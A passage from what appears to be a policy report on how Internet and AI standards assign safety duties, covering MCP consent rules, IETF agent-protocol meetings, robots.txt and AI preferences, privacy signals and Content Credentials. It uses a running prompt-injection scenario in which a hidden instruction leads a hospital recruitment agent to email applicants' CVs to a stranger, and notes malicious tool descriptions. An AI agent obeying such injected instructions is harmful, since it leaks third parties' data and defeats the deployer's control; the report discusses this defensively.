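Device brands compared prices when they bought chips and basic software, and suppliers kept their prices down by using a single password for every unit. Some brands put their name on an almost finished product and had few engineers who could change it. Brands also could not charge more for security, because buyers could not see it. Shops made their money on the sale, and a more complicated set-up would have meant more returns. Owners had little reason to act while their cameras still worked. Even if they had known about the problem, some could not have fixed it, because the maker had built the password into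 the software and they could not change it from the settings page.

That left the Internet provider, which could often see that a customer's camera was contacting thousands of strangers. Providers had little incentive to disconnect it, because doing so meant an angry phone call and perhaps a lost customer, while the flood hit someone else's network. Providers can be effective when they act. Lone and colleagues cite a study of providers that cut off customers whose devices attackers could use in reflected floods. About 87% of those customers fixed the device, even though it was no danger to them and they could easily have left the quarantine without fixing it. A voluntary American code from 2012 already asked providers to act against networks of hijacked devices, but they refused when the regulator asked them to state publicly whether they would comply.

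In 2017 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued D-Link, which makes routers and cameras, over poor security. Luckie and colleagues report that a judge found the FTC had not shown sufficient harm to consumers. Much of the damage from a hijacked camera falls on strangers, so a legal test based on harm to the buyer will tend to miss it. Some governments have since passed laws that directly address factory passwords on connected devices.

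### How far the comparison with AI holds

The IETF could not see who had installed its filter or switch it on for them. A model maker that sells access online, by contrast, can monitor requests for signs of misuse, retrain the model, add a check or cut off a customer. Its changes can reach customers without their having to buy or reconfigure equipment. Such a company therefore has a weak argument if it says safety must be left to deployers because nobody upstream can act after release.

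But a company that can act may have little reason to. Internet providers could see the infected cameras too, and the applicants whom a leak at the hospital would harm are not the model maker's customers. The model maker has more at stake than the camera brands had, because its customers can compare how well models resist prompt injection and may leave after a public failure. The strength of that pressure will depend on whether outsiders can measure the failures, as the Spoofer project did for networks. Like the connector company, the model maker cannot tell which emails are normal business for the hospital.

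The lesson about defaults applies well to AI agents. Warnings persuaded few operators to filter, even when the warning named their own network and explained the repair. A line in a model's documentation advising deployers to limit an agent's access is weaker than those warnings. The evidence concerns routers, not AI software, but busy hospital staff are unlikely to be more diligent about such settings than professional network engineers. An application builder could sell the agent with restricted access, so that the hospital would have to choose to widen it.

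The comparison is weaker for the test itself. A router can check exactly whether an address falls within a range, and a carrier can check whether a route conflicts with a signature, but no test for prompt injection is that exact. The closest equivalent to BCP 38 is the list of approved addresses from the connector example, since it applies to what leaves the hospital. That rule is exact and easy to check. It also protects the deployer's own data as well as the applicants', so the deployer has more incentive to apply it than network operators had to apply BCP 38. It would not stop a hidden instruction from changing how the agent ranks the candidates.

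RPKI also suggests that persuading a few large companies may be enough. If the main platforms refused connectors that lack an approval step, as the carriers refused invalid routes, small deployers would benefit without doing anything. Browser makers and payment-card companies use their position in a similar way. But the carriers had a clear test and evidence that enforcing it would lose them little traffic, and AI platforms would want a similar test and similar evidence.

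Open-weight models bring back much of the older problem, because their makers publish the trained model for anyone to download. The maker then cannot withdraw a copy, force anyone to install a safer version or see how people use the model, and a skilled user can retrain it to remove its safeguards. As with the cameras, the maker's best chance to act is before release, through training, testing and the default settings of any software that comes with the model.

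Many customers, however, rent access to an open-weight model from a platform instead of running it on their own machines. The platform can monitor requests and cut off customers, as a model maker that sells access can, so a standard could require it to do both. No company can do this for copies that people run on their own computers, so a standard that relied on monitoring could apply only to the user.

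## Who must obtain consent and isolate tools under agent protocols

AI agents send email, open files and search databases through tools, which application builders most often connect using the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP's developers expect the AI application to ask the user's permission before a tool runs, but they have not clearly made this a binding rule. They leave the job of isolating a local tool from the rest of the computer to whoever deploys it.

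### How an agent uses a tool

The Model Context Protocol specification defines three roles. The *host* is the AI application that the user runs, such as the hospital's recruitment software. A *client* is the component inside the host that handles a connection to a server. A *server*, such as the mailbox connector, is the service that offers the tools. It can be a small program on the user's own computer.

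The client first asks the server for a list of its tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts, and the host passes this list to the model. To send an email, the model produces a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and fills in the address, text and attachments. The host can pause to show this request to a person before the client sends it to the server. The server then sends the email and reports back to the client, and the host passes the report to the model before its next step.

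The server receives only the finished request. The host also has the conversation and documents that led to it, so the host is the better place to ask for permission.

The model reads tool descriptions, so a malicious server could hide instructions in them. Under the specification, developers should treat these descriptions as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but its security section does not explain how a host should decide which servers to trust.

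### The lower-case "must"

The MCP specification's main rule on consent is "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". However, the specification gives words such as MUST and SHOULD their IETF meanings only when they are capitalised, and this "must" is in lower case. The rules that hosts must have consent before they expose a user's data to a server or pass it on elsewhere also use a lower-case "must". The specification adds that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", and that implementors SHOULD build robust consent and authorisation flows. That SHOULD is the only capitalised requirement word in the security section.

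This was the wording in June 2026, before MCP's latest revision came out on 28 July. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists more than two dozen changes in the final revision, and none of them concerns the consent rules.

It is unclear whether a company that never asks for consent has broken the standard. The company could argue that the only formal requirement is a SHOULD, which allows exceptions for good reasons. A customer could reply that a lowercase "must" keeps its ordinary English meaning and that, as Leiba wrote for the IETF, a sentence can be a requirement without capitals. A hospital whose contract demanded only "conformity with MCP" would therefore have an argument against the application builder, but might not win.

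Even with "must" in capital letters, the requirement would leave open how long consent lasts. A host could ask before every tool call, or only once when the user connects a mailbox, and either might count as consent "before invoking any tool". Another sentence in the section requires users to understand all data access and operations, though few will ever read the specification.

MCP cannot enforce its principles, because software cannot determine from a message whether a person really approved an action, but the specification could still make them binding, as the IETF's own use of MUST shows. A better reason for caution is that agents differ. A programmer's agent may run the same harmless test hundreds of times a day, and a strict rule to ask each time would either make the agent useless or train the programmer to click "yes" without reading. The specification could still have required consent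 for a narrower class of actions, such as deleting data or sending it outside the organisation.

### The rules that do bind

The July 2026 revision of the MCP specification has normative security requirements, although an Internet-Draft on MCP's security says the specification has none. Internet-Drafts are working documents that anyone can submit to the IETF, and they do not represent the organisation's view.

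The clearest counterexamples concern authorisation. MCP uses OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a person give one program access to an account at another service without sharing a password. The program sends the person to an authorisation server, receives a short-lived code and exchanges it for access. A program that deals with several authorisation servers could send one server's code to another by mistake. Under the new revision, if the response includes the name of the server that issued the code, clients MUST therefore check it against the name they recorded earlier. They also MUST NOT reuse credentials from one authorisation server with another.

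Even here, part of the protection depends on the authorisation server. It SHOULD include its name in the response but is not strictly required to, and if it leaves the name out, the client has nothing to compare.

These rules also have limited reach. Under the Model Context Protocol specification's general provisions, every implementation MUST support the base protocol but MAY leave out other components, including authorisation. The authorisation rules cover connections over HTTP, the protocol of the web, but not connections to a program on the same computer. The Internet-Draft would have been right to claim, more narrowly, that no capitalised MUST requires a person to approve a tool call.

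| Duty | Who has it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain consent before invoking a tool | Host | Lower-case "must" |
| Not pass a user's data on without consent | Host | Lower-case "must not" |
| Build consent and authorisation flows | Implementors | SHOULD |
| Check who issued an authorisation code, if the response names the issuer | Client | MUST, if it uses MCP's authorisation |
| Keep credentials for different authorisation servers apart | Client | MUST, if it uses MCP's authorisation |
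| Isolate local servers that run with reduced rights | The deployment | Project security policy |

Much as in the old email standard, the strict rules cover what two pieces of software exchange, and the looser rules cover what happens between the software and a person.

### Local connections

According to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP's designers originally had in mind a single AI application (the host) talking to a program on the same computer (the server). The two communicate through standard input and output, or stdio, the basic channels programs use to pass text to each other. The host starts the server, which may run with the same rights as the host, so if the recruiter can open a file, the server probably can too.

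In 2026 OX Security reported that MCP's way of starting local servers could let attackers run commands on users' machines. Anthropic, which created MCP, replied that the behaviour was "expected".

Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* takes a similar position. It says that a malicious local server can already run any code because somebody has started it, and that the official software libraries do not protect the host and the server from each other. A deployment that runs local servers with reduced rights is responsible for enforcing that isolation. The maintainers do accept reports of other failures in their own code, including leaked access tokens and escapes from a sandbox (a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach).

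There is a good case for this division. An installed program can usually do whatever the person who installed it can do, and a library that passes messages between two programs is poorly suited to controlling either of them. Operating systems already have sandboxes to restrict programs. A library also cannot distinguish a malicious server from a useful one that needs broad access, such as a file management tool.

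However, a person who adds a connector from a menu may not realise that this installs a program with access to their files. A change in the shared libraries would also reach far more products than advice to each deployment. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, the main official libraries are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, and the maintainers write in their security policy that many MCP vulnerabilities come from patterns that several libraries share. Experience with routers also suggests that few deployers will set up isolation themselves.

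Anthropic seems right that the operating system is the place to contain a local server, but that doesn't mean every deployer should have to arrange this. An application builder that ships a local server with its product could start it in a sandbox by default, and the official libraries could make that easy. The policy's word "deployments" doesn't specify whether the builder or the customer should do it, so a hospital and its supplier could each reasonably think it means the other.

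### What the July 2026 revision changed

Before July, a client opened a session with a server, and the server could assign an identifier that the client repeated in every later request. This tied the client to one copy of the server, which made large services awkward to run. The new revision removes sessions, and each request carries the information any copy of the server needs to answer it.

Akamai, which sells security services, published an analysis of the revision before the final release. *The New MCP Specification*, by Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, found that the revision removes some risks. An attacker can no longer impersonate a user by stealing a session identifier, because the protocol no longer uses them. Servers can no longer send a user unexpected requests at any moment. Stricter authorisation rules also make it harder to steal or misuse credentials.

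Other work has shifted to server developers. A server that has to remember something between requests now gives the client a reference, called a handle, which the client sends back later. If the mailbox connector numbered its draft emails in order, a client could change one digit and ask for another customer's draft. The connector's developers therefore have to make handles hard to guess and check that each belongs to the customer who presents it. The specification contains a warning to verify such data but, according to Zavodchik and colleagues, no standard method for doing so.

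Clients can also attach extra information to a request, and the protocol does not verify it. A server that accepted a label such as "administrator" without checking would give a stranger an administrator's rights. Long-running tasks are another new burden. A client can start one using almost no resources, but the server may need a lot of memory and computing time to finish it, so the server's developers have to set limits.

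The examples support the conclusion that the revision improved the protection of the connection and left each server's developers to protect the data behind it. Zavodchik and colleagues go further, concluding that building the critical security boundaries is now "entirely up to the developers". Their own list of removed risks shows that this is too strong, and Akamai sells products to companies that worry about such boundaries.

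Two of the changes directly affect consent. The first makes it much easier for servers to ask users for confirmation during a tool call. Previously, servers could do this only over a connection that both sides kept open. Now a server can reply that it needs more input, and the client repeats the request with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this to ask users before its tools start a project that costs money or run a query that would delete data. The revision doesn't require servers to ask for confirmation.

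The second is an optional extension called MCP Apps, which lets a server display forms and other interactive panels inside the AI application. The host must run each panel in a sandboxed frame, so a malicious panel should not be able to take over the application. The panel can still show the user a false prompt and collect what they type, so permission requests protect users less if they cannot tell which company wrote them.

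### The recruitment agent under MCP's rules

MCP's authorisation rules would not stop the email that carries the applicants' files out of the hospital, because the recruitment software has valid permission to use the mailbox and stays within that permission.

The consent rules cover the case better. The host must not pass a user's data elsewhere without consent, and nobody consented to this email. MCP assigns the duty to obtain consent to the host, so it is not an unassigned duty in the first section's sense. But MCP's hosts, clients and servers are software, and a contract or a court needs a company to hold responsible. The application builder wrote the host and the hospital runs it. If the builder included an approval step and the hospital switched it off, each could say that the other was responsible for the host's behaviour.

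The builder might also argue that the recruiter consented by clicking "allow this agent to send email" on the first day. If the agent works through applications overnight, when nobody is there to approve each email, a standing permission may be the only practical kind. That permission would cover an email containing the stolen files as well as an interview invitation. The applicants have no say, because MCP calls for consent only from the user.

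The connector company could use the new confirmation mechanism. Its server could respond to the request by asking for approval and listing the address and the number of attachments. The recruitment software would show this to the recruiter and resend the request with the recruiter's answer. A recruiter who saw 11 CVs going to an unknown address would have a fair chance of noticing the problem. But the connector company would have to trust the recruitment software to put the question to a person, because badly designed software could answer "yes" itself.

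The hospital could now add its own check. Requests over HTTP must now carry the tool's name in a header, a short label outside the main message, so that a gateway can allow or block a tool without reading the rest. The hospital can't block the email tool entirely, because the agent needs to send some emails. But the connector company can choose to copy particular inputs into headers too. If it copied the recipient's address, the hospital's gateway could compare it with a list of approved addresses.

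Zavodchik and colleagues point out that every intermediary and logging system that handles these headers can read them, so the hospital would be spreading applicants' email addresses across more systems. An attacker might also put one address in the header and another in the message. The revision includes an error code for headers that do not match, but the connector has to compare the two correctly. If the recruitment software runs on the builder's servers, its requests may never pass through the hospital's network.

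If the connector is a local program, isolating it in a sandbox could also keep it from accessing the payroll files on a recruiter's computer. The sandbox would not prevent this leak, because the connector needs access to email and the agent already has the applicants' files.

### A2A and WebMCP

Two other protocols put the main checks in different places. Agent2Agent (A2A), which also belongs to the Linux Foundation, is for agents that pass tasks to other agents, often at another company. The receiving agent's operator has to decide who may give the agent tasks and what it may do for them. The company that sent the task generally cannot see which tools the other agent uses, so it cannot ask its user to approve each use. If the hospital's agent handed background checks to a contractor's agent, the recruiter could approve the handover but not the steps that followed.

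WebMCP, a proposal from a W3C community group and not a W3C standard, would let a web page offer tools to an agent in the visitor's browser. The browser would sit between the page and the agent, which makes it a natural place for a permission prompt. This is an advantage over MCP because the few companies that make nearly all browsers could apply the same rule on every website. The browser still could not determine whether a particular request made sense for the user's work, and website owners would still have to make their tools behave as described.

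### The IETF's meeting on agent protocols

On 23 July 2026, five days before MCP's revision, the IETF held a session in Vienna on whether to form a working group, called agentproto, to write protocols for agents. The attendance list has 368 names. The proposed group would design a way for agents and tools to hold long conversations that mix text, audio and video, and a framework showing how this fits with other protocols. MCP and A2A could then run on top of it.

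The chairs asked for a show of hands on eight questions. The IETF (2026) minutes, which are still a draft, include these results:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Should a group form with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
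| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

The participants wanted a group, but not the one proposed, and they disagreed about what was wrong with it. Brian Trammell wanted the smallest useful set of new building blocks. Stephen Farrell suggested dropping the framework and waiting until someone had shown that agents could pass complicated permissions around safely. Arnaud Taddei also opposed the framework, but wanted the group to concentrate on combining text, audio and video. The vote on scope was therefore not a vote to add safety duties. The chairs took the results to a mailing list because a show of hands does not bind the IETF.

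The answers on implementation may matter more in the long run. More than three times as many people offered to write or review drafts as offered to implement them, and adoption is voluntary. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the MCP and A2A communities, whose protocols already handle this work at scale, would rebuild them on a new IETF foundation.

The proposed charter in the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026) puts "AI agent behavioral security" out of scope, such as preventing a model from hallucinating (producing false statements). Limiting the damage through a confirmation message to the user would be in scope, but designing the screen that shows the message would not. The group could therefore standardise a request for approval and leave the application builder to decide whether the recruiter sees "Send 11 applicants' files to this address?" or only "Continue?".

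Altanai Bisht objected to leaving behavioural security out entirely. Bisht wanted a protocol to carry signals that would help applications detect misuse such as fake calls, but did not expect it to solve the problem of deepfakes.

The IETF could standardise a record that makes a model's bad judgement easier to find, though it cannot standardise good judgement.

The charter leaves permissions to the OAuth working group and agent identity to the WIMSE group. Suresh Krishnan, one of the proposal's presenters, said he expected the OAuth group to handle what an agent may do and how its limits reach other systems. Kathleen Moriarty had noted in the meeting's chat that people had found OAuth a poor fit for agents, and that proposals to deal with this existed. The chairs said that agentproto could coordinate with other groups but not direct them. Splitting the work by expertise makes sense, but a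 gap could remain if each group expects another to fill it.

Mark Nottingham asked in the chat why building this into a protocol was better than managing it at the endpoints. Part of the reply was that an endpoint here is the program people call an agent. Several companies make and run that program, which raises the old difficulty with the end-to-end argument again.

### Who owns an agent's actions

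Naveed Ihsanullah raised a problem that none of the proposed documents clearly covered. The charter was meant to let people audit what an agent had done and withdraw its access. But sessions end and credentials expire, and an audit is useful only if it identifies who was responsible. OAuth and WIMSE deal with credentials for running software. Ihsanullah asked whether the group would treat a durable owner as a missing building block or assume that someone else was handling it, and if so, who. The minutes record no answer. Thomas Hardjono had asked a similar question about legal liability and said that the American Bar Association was interested.

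In the hospital example, an applicant finds the stolen files online months after the leak. The connector's log may show that the email was sent with a valid credential, but that credential has since expired and the builder has replaced the agent. The log alone does not show whether the hospital, the builder or a contractor was responsible for the agent when the email was sent.

In May 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested an IETF session on how to hold the users and operators of agents accountable when agents act across several services. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, shortly before its Vienna meeting, but it held an AUDIT session at its next meeting, IETF 127 in San Francisco. The agenda set aside half an hour to discuss the scope and charter, after examples from consumers' agents, companies' cloud services, and recorded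 speech and text.

In an Internet-Draft on the IETF website, Kühlewind points out that ordinary logs often capture isolated events, while an audit of an agent has to connect what the user wanted, who passed the task to whom, what each party had permission to do and what happened. Under the proposed architecture, each system would produce its own records and pass along enough information to link them. In the hospital's case, the records could show that a recruiter asked for a ranking of candidates and that the agent then sent their files to a stranger. MCP's July revision helps a little by documenting a common way to attach tracing labels to requests. It also begins to phase out MCP's own logging feature and points developers to outside tools.

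Others are working on the agent's identity and permissions. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two unrelated proposals that are both called AAuth. Dick Hardt's proposal has become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, another standards organisation. The other proposal, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, would extend OAuth. The WIMSE group has a third project, on managing AI identities.

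At the Vienna meeting, Hardt said his proposal ties an agent's many interactions to a "mission", the goal they serve. Ted Hardie replied that a token showing that a request belongs to a mission differs from one that authorises an action, and that the two should stay separate. The distinction would matter to the hospital because the stolen files were emailed out during a genuine recruitment task. A "recruitment" label would have been accurate, but it would not have been a reason to allow the email.

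*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026), an earlier article about the San Francisco meeting, calls liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. It also explains that identity alone is of limited use, because a service may know exactly which software is making a request and still not know whether to allow it. It may also be unclear whether an identifier refers to a product, one running copy of it, or an agent created by another agent.

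Flanagan worries mainly about privacy, because a record of what a person asked an agent to do can reveal much more than a list of the websites they visited. Her example is someone who needs a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Services could work out such details if they could link an agent's activities to each other and to its user. Flanagan notes that a service can often check an agent's authority without learning who granted it. An audit system could do the same by showing the connector company only proof of permission, while the hospital kept the recruiter's name for an investigator who needed it.

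## Web signals for AI crawlers, tracking and synthetic media

Some web standards let one party state a wish or a fact and leave the receiver to decide how to respond. Website owners use these signals to ask crawlers to stay away, users send them to refuse tracking, and makers of images and video attach them to show where a file came from.

### robots.txt

A crawler is a program that automatically visits and copies web pages, for uses such as search engines or model training. Since 1994, website owners have used a file called robots.txt to state which pages crawlers may visit. The owner writes a crawler's name, or an asterisk for all crawlers, and lists the paths to avoid.

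The IETF published a formal version of the robots.txt rules in 2022 as *RFC 9309*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues. *RFC 9309* states that crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules and that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". A site owner who needs to keep visitors out should use a password or something similar, since listing a private path in robots.txt makes it easier to find.

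RFC 9309 nevertheless requires a crawler that successfully downloads a site's robots.txt file to follow the rules it can read, but doesn't clearly require a crawler to look for the file. A company whose crawler never looks could therefore argue that it has only declined a request, while a company whose crawler reads the file and disobeys it is plainly in breach of the standard.

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) tested how bots responded to changes in the robots.txt file on the websites of the researchers' own institution. The researchers first asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, then limited them to a few pages, and finally barred most bots from the whole site. AI search crawlers scored about 0.90, 0.67 and 0.35 on these restrictions, where 1 means full compliance. The first score may overstate their compliance, because a crawler that seldom visits leaves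 long gaps anyway. The last score is the most worrying because it suggests that most of these crawlers' requests went to pages the owner had closed to them.

Other studies have found better compliance. According to *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), one earlier study found that AI bots complied moderately well and that impostors using their names caused some of the violations. Another found that the major AI crawlers generally respected robots.txt. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) reports that compliance varies by type of bot.

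More recent data show that few AI crawler requests are for robots.txt, but this is weak evidence that the crawlers fail to check it. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports data from ScalePost, a company that tracks AI traffic to more than 50 publisher sites. In 30 days, crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests, of which 0.15% were for robots.txt. That is still about 1.5 million requests, or an average of up to 1,000 per site per day. RFC 9309 generally allows a crawler to keep its copy of the file for 24 hours, so these crawlers could all have checked each site daily and produced the same percentage.

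### AI Preferences

The robots.txt rules cover only whether a crawler may fetch a page, not how anyone uses the content afterwards. Google made this point in a video in October 2026, according to *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026). A site owner who wants to appear in search results but not in training data has to know all the crawlers' names, and depends on companies running a separate crawler for each purpose.

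The IETF's AI Preferences group (AIPREF) has spent nearly two years on a common vocabulary for such wishes. The website is the sender, and any company that collects its content is the reader. The draft of September 2026 has three categories, as the Japanese blogger 日高 (2026), in *「検索はOK、学習はNG」をrobots.txtに書く草案*, explains:

- *train-ai*: using content to change what a generative model has learned.
- *ai-use*: giving content to such a model as input when the user did not supply it, as a chatbot does when it looks something up.
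- *search*: using content in an application that mainly selects pages and sends people to them.

The owner can allow or refuse each use, or say nothing about it. The August version of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) treats silence as "unknown" and lets whoever receives the preference choose a default. If two statements conflict, the stricter one applies. These rules only establish what the owner wants. The recipient "has a choice whether to follow" the preference, and the draft does not cover how to make that choice.

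The charter on the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page also excludes technical enforcement, crawler authentication and auditing of AI training. The standard therefore does not make anyone responsible for obeying AI preferences. If a law or contract does, the standard provides no way to check whether a company has complied.

This restraint is reasonable because copyright law differs between countries, and a committee of engineers has no authority to decide whether training on a newspaper article is lawful. A strict rule that every crawler must obey every owner would also bind web archives as well as model makers. *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* (Noble, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, defends crawling because people use it to find, preserve and analyse information.

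The group has also struggled to agree. It planned to send its two main drafts, the vocabulary and a method for attaching it to content, to the IETF's leadership in August 2026. A chair said at a meeting in March that the group had removed many of the contentious terms from the vocabulary, according to the minutes (IETF, 2026). The September draft added the *ai-use* category and still carried a notice that it did not reflect consensus. In November, *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reported that the group had largely settled what "training" and "search" mean but was still arguing about other uses by AI.

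Four large companies have acted before the group finished its work. On 30 October, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted his own proposal, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, which has no formal standing at the IETF. The proposal lets a site owner refuse AI training by adding an entry to robots.txt that names AI training where a crawler's name would normally go and lists the paths the refusal covers. The owner then doesn't have to name each company's crawler separately.

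Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Anthropic has begun to build support for the proposed opt-out and that Microsoft will honour it from 1 February 2027. Google plans to follow in early 2027. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI calls its support voluntary and promises it "in the coming months". Meta has not committed to the proposal. Cooper thinks it could become the standard in practice whatever the IETF decides, but notes that it offers no equivalent choice for search.

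Abu-Fadel reports that Paul Bannister of the media company Raptive calls the proposal "window dressing" because the four companies have not promised to avoid buying content from other scrapers. AIPREF's drafts have a related weakness, because a page carries no preference about its use if its owner bars crawlers from it. The owner therefore has not stated whether a company may train on a copy obtained elsewhere.

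### Web Bot Auth

A website that wants to treat some crawlers differently from others has to know which one is visiting. Crawlers identify themselves by name, but anyone can copy a name. The IETF's Web Bot Auth group is working on a way for crawlers to prove their identity. In outline, the crawler's operator (the sender) signs each request with a private key, and the website (the reader) checks the signature with the matching public key.

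The group's *DRAFT Charter* covers crawlers for search, archives and AI training, and agents that fetch pages for a user. It excludes defining a vocabulary for bots' intentions and sharing bots' reputations between websites. A newspaper could therefore confirm that a bot belongs to a certain AI company, but the protocol would not show whether the company planned to train on the paper's articles or had ignored another newspaper's wishes.

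*W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) describes the two groups as working on different problems, though their standards could work together. Robots.txt is only a request, which a crawler can ignore. If crawlers had to prove their identity, a website could block any bot that lacks a valid signature or whose operator has broken its rules before. This would stop impostors, much as carriers reject false routes. It would not stop a crawler that pretends to be a person's browser, because the charter excludes methods for telling bots from people.

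Under its charter, the group should avoid creating new "choke points". If most websites accepted only bots that a few large platforms had approved, a new search engine or a small archive might struggle to crawl them. This is a reasonable reason to leave reputation out, but each website then has to judge every crawler on its own.

### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Two privacy signals show how such signals fare with and without legal backing. Both work in almost the same way. A browser adds a short header to its requests, and the website reads it.

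Do Not Track let people use their browser to ask companies not to follow them from site to site. W3C began to standardise it in 2011. One document defined the signal and another described how a site should comply, but compliance was voluntary. In 2012 Microsoft turned the signal on by default in a new version of its browser, and advertisers objected that a default did not express the user's wishes. A few companies honoured Do Not Track, but most ignored it. W3C closed the working group in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted its work.

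In 2013, California passed a law that only required websites to disclose how they responded to the Do Not Track signal. A website could comply by stating in its privacy policy that it did not respond to it.

Global Privacy Control, a signal launched in 2020, lets users tell websites not to sell or share their personal data. Under California's privacy rules, covered businesses must treat the signal as a valid request to opt out. In August 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims by the state's attorney general, including that it had failed to process these signals.

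The law gave the signal a fixed meaning without changing the technology, so a company could no longer claim to understand "tracking" differently. It also specified which businesses had to act, and an official could test their websites and take them to court. The 2013 law had none of these provisions, although it came from the same state and covered nearly the same kind of header. The comparison is imperfect because Global Privacy Control is a narrower request than Do Not Track was, so companies may find it easier to accept.

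Even a legal duty does not guarantee compliance. *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (Hausladen et al., 2025) tested more than 11,000 websites and found that many did not opt users out when they received the signal. A 2025 California law also places a duty on browsers, which must offer an opt-out signal from January 2027.

AI training preferences fall somewhere between the two. Cooper notes that companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to following machine-readable preferences. The code is voluntary, but companies use it to show compliance with the AI Act. A preference that the IETF treats as optional can therefore matter in Europe for companies that have signed the code, while a small scraper that hasn't signed it has made no such commitment.

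### Content Credentials

Content Credentials state a fact about a file. The specification comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Suppose that a company's image generator makes a picture of a flood:

1. The generator writes a record stating that an AI system made the picture.
2. It calculates a hash, a kind of checksum, from the picture and adds it to the record.
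3. It signs the record with the company's secret key and attaches it to the file, along with a certificate that identifies the signer.
4. A viewer's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted ones.

If someone later crops the picture in an editor that supports the standard, the editor can add a second signed record that refers to the first. The signature proves who made the statement and that nobody has altered the file since, but not that the statement is true. Most files have never had credentials, so a file without them may be genuine or fake.

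The credentials are also easy to lose. Social media platforms usually compress uploaded files and may discard the attached record in the process. A screenshot also omits the record. Some companies add an invisible watermark to the picture itself so that software can find the record again, but a platform still has to look for the watermark. A platform that keeps the record can still put it where few people will see it.

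In October 2025 the Washington Post tested whether eight platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, would tell viewers that a video was fake. Its journalists made the video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which attached Content Credentials to its files, and uploaded it to each platform. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, and viewers had to open the description to find the notice. One video cannot establish how often each platform fails, but this one should have been an easy case because it came from a well-known generator with its credentials attached. Several of the companies that run these platforms had also publicly supported the Content Credentials standard.

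Nobody in this test clearly broke the C2PA standard. OpenAI had signed the file, and the platforms had no duty under the standard to tell their users.

### Who has to mark, keep and show a label

Article 50 of the EU AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act turn parts of this chain into legal duties but divide those duties differently. California's law is shown here as amended in October 2025.

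| Task | EU AI Act, Article 50 | California's AI Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the file | The provider of the AI system, for synthetic text, images, audio and video | The maker of a generator with more than a million monthly users, for images, audio and video |
| Keep the mark | No duty on platforms | Large online platforms must not knowingly remove it, from January 2027 |
| Show a label | The deployer, for deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest | Large online platforms, from January 2027; makers must also offer users a visible label |

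Article 50 of the EU's AI Act applies from 2 August 2026, though lawmakers later agreed to give generators already on the market a few more months to add the machine-readable mark. California moved the start date for its duties on AI makers to 2 August 2026 as well.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make their marks as robust as is technically feasible. This gives providers a reason to use watermarks that survive compression, but whether a mark reaches the viewer also depends on platforms that Article 50 does not bind, so the duty is partly misplaced. The Digital Services Act lists deepfake labels among the measures the largest platforms can take against serious risks, which is weaker than a direct duty to keep every mark.

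The duty to show a label also does not cover people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes them. A political consultant who publishes a deepfake for a client has to disclose it, but someone who posts the same video as a private joke does not. People who then share the video for personal purposes have no duty under Article 50 either.

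California puts more of the work on companies that can do it for many people at once. A large platform will have to check uploads for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, tell users when the data show that AI made or substantially altered the content, and let them inspect the details. Under these rules, a large platform that found the credentials in a repeat of the Washington Post's test but did not show users any of this information would break the law.

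The California law also regulates how generators are licensed and distributed. A maker that licenses its system to an application builder must require the builder, by contract, to keep the marking function. If the maker learns that the builder has disabled this function, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. From 2027, platforms that host generators for download must not knowingly offer ones that fail to add the required marks. This rule covers some open-weight models.

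Much will depend on the word "knowingly". A platform might argue that its compression software removed the data by accident, though that argument weakens once someone has told the platform about the removal. A person who wants to deceive can still upload a video with no mark for the platform to find, either by running a modified open-weight generator or by filming a screen with a phone.

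## How ISO, ETSI and NIST documents assign tasks to organisations

Some standards set out how organisations that make, sell or use AI should manage the risks, rather than covering the messages and files that pass between them. The main ISO and NIST documents leave each organisation to agree with its partners who does what. A European standard from ETSI names a responsible role in most of its provisions.

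### The roles in ISO/IEC 22989

ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) supplies the vocabulary for ISO's other AI standards. It defines six main roles:

- An *AI producer* designs and develops AI systems.
- An *AI provider* supplies products or services that use them.
- An *AI customer* uses such a product or service.
- An *AI partner* does related work, such as supplying data, integrating systems or auditing them.
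- An *AI subject* is a person or organisation that the system affects.
- *Relevant authorities* make and enforce the rules.

An organisation can have several of these roles at once. In the hospital case, the application builder is a customer of the model maker and a provider to the hospital. The job applicants are AI subjects.

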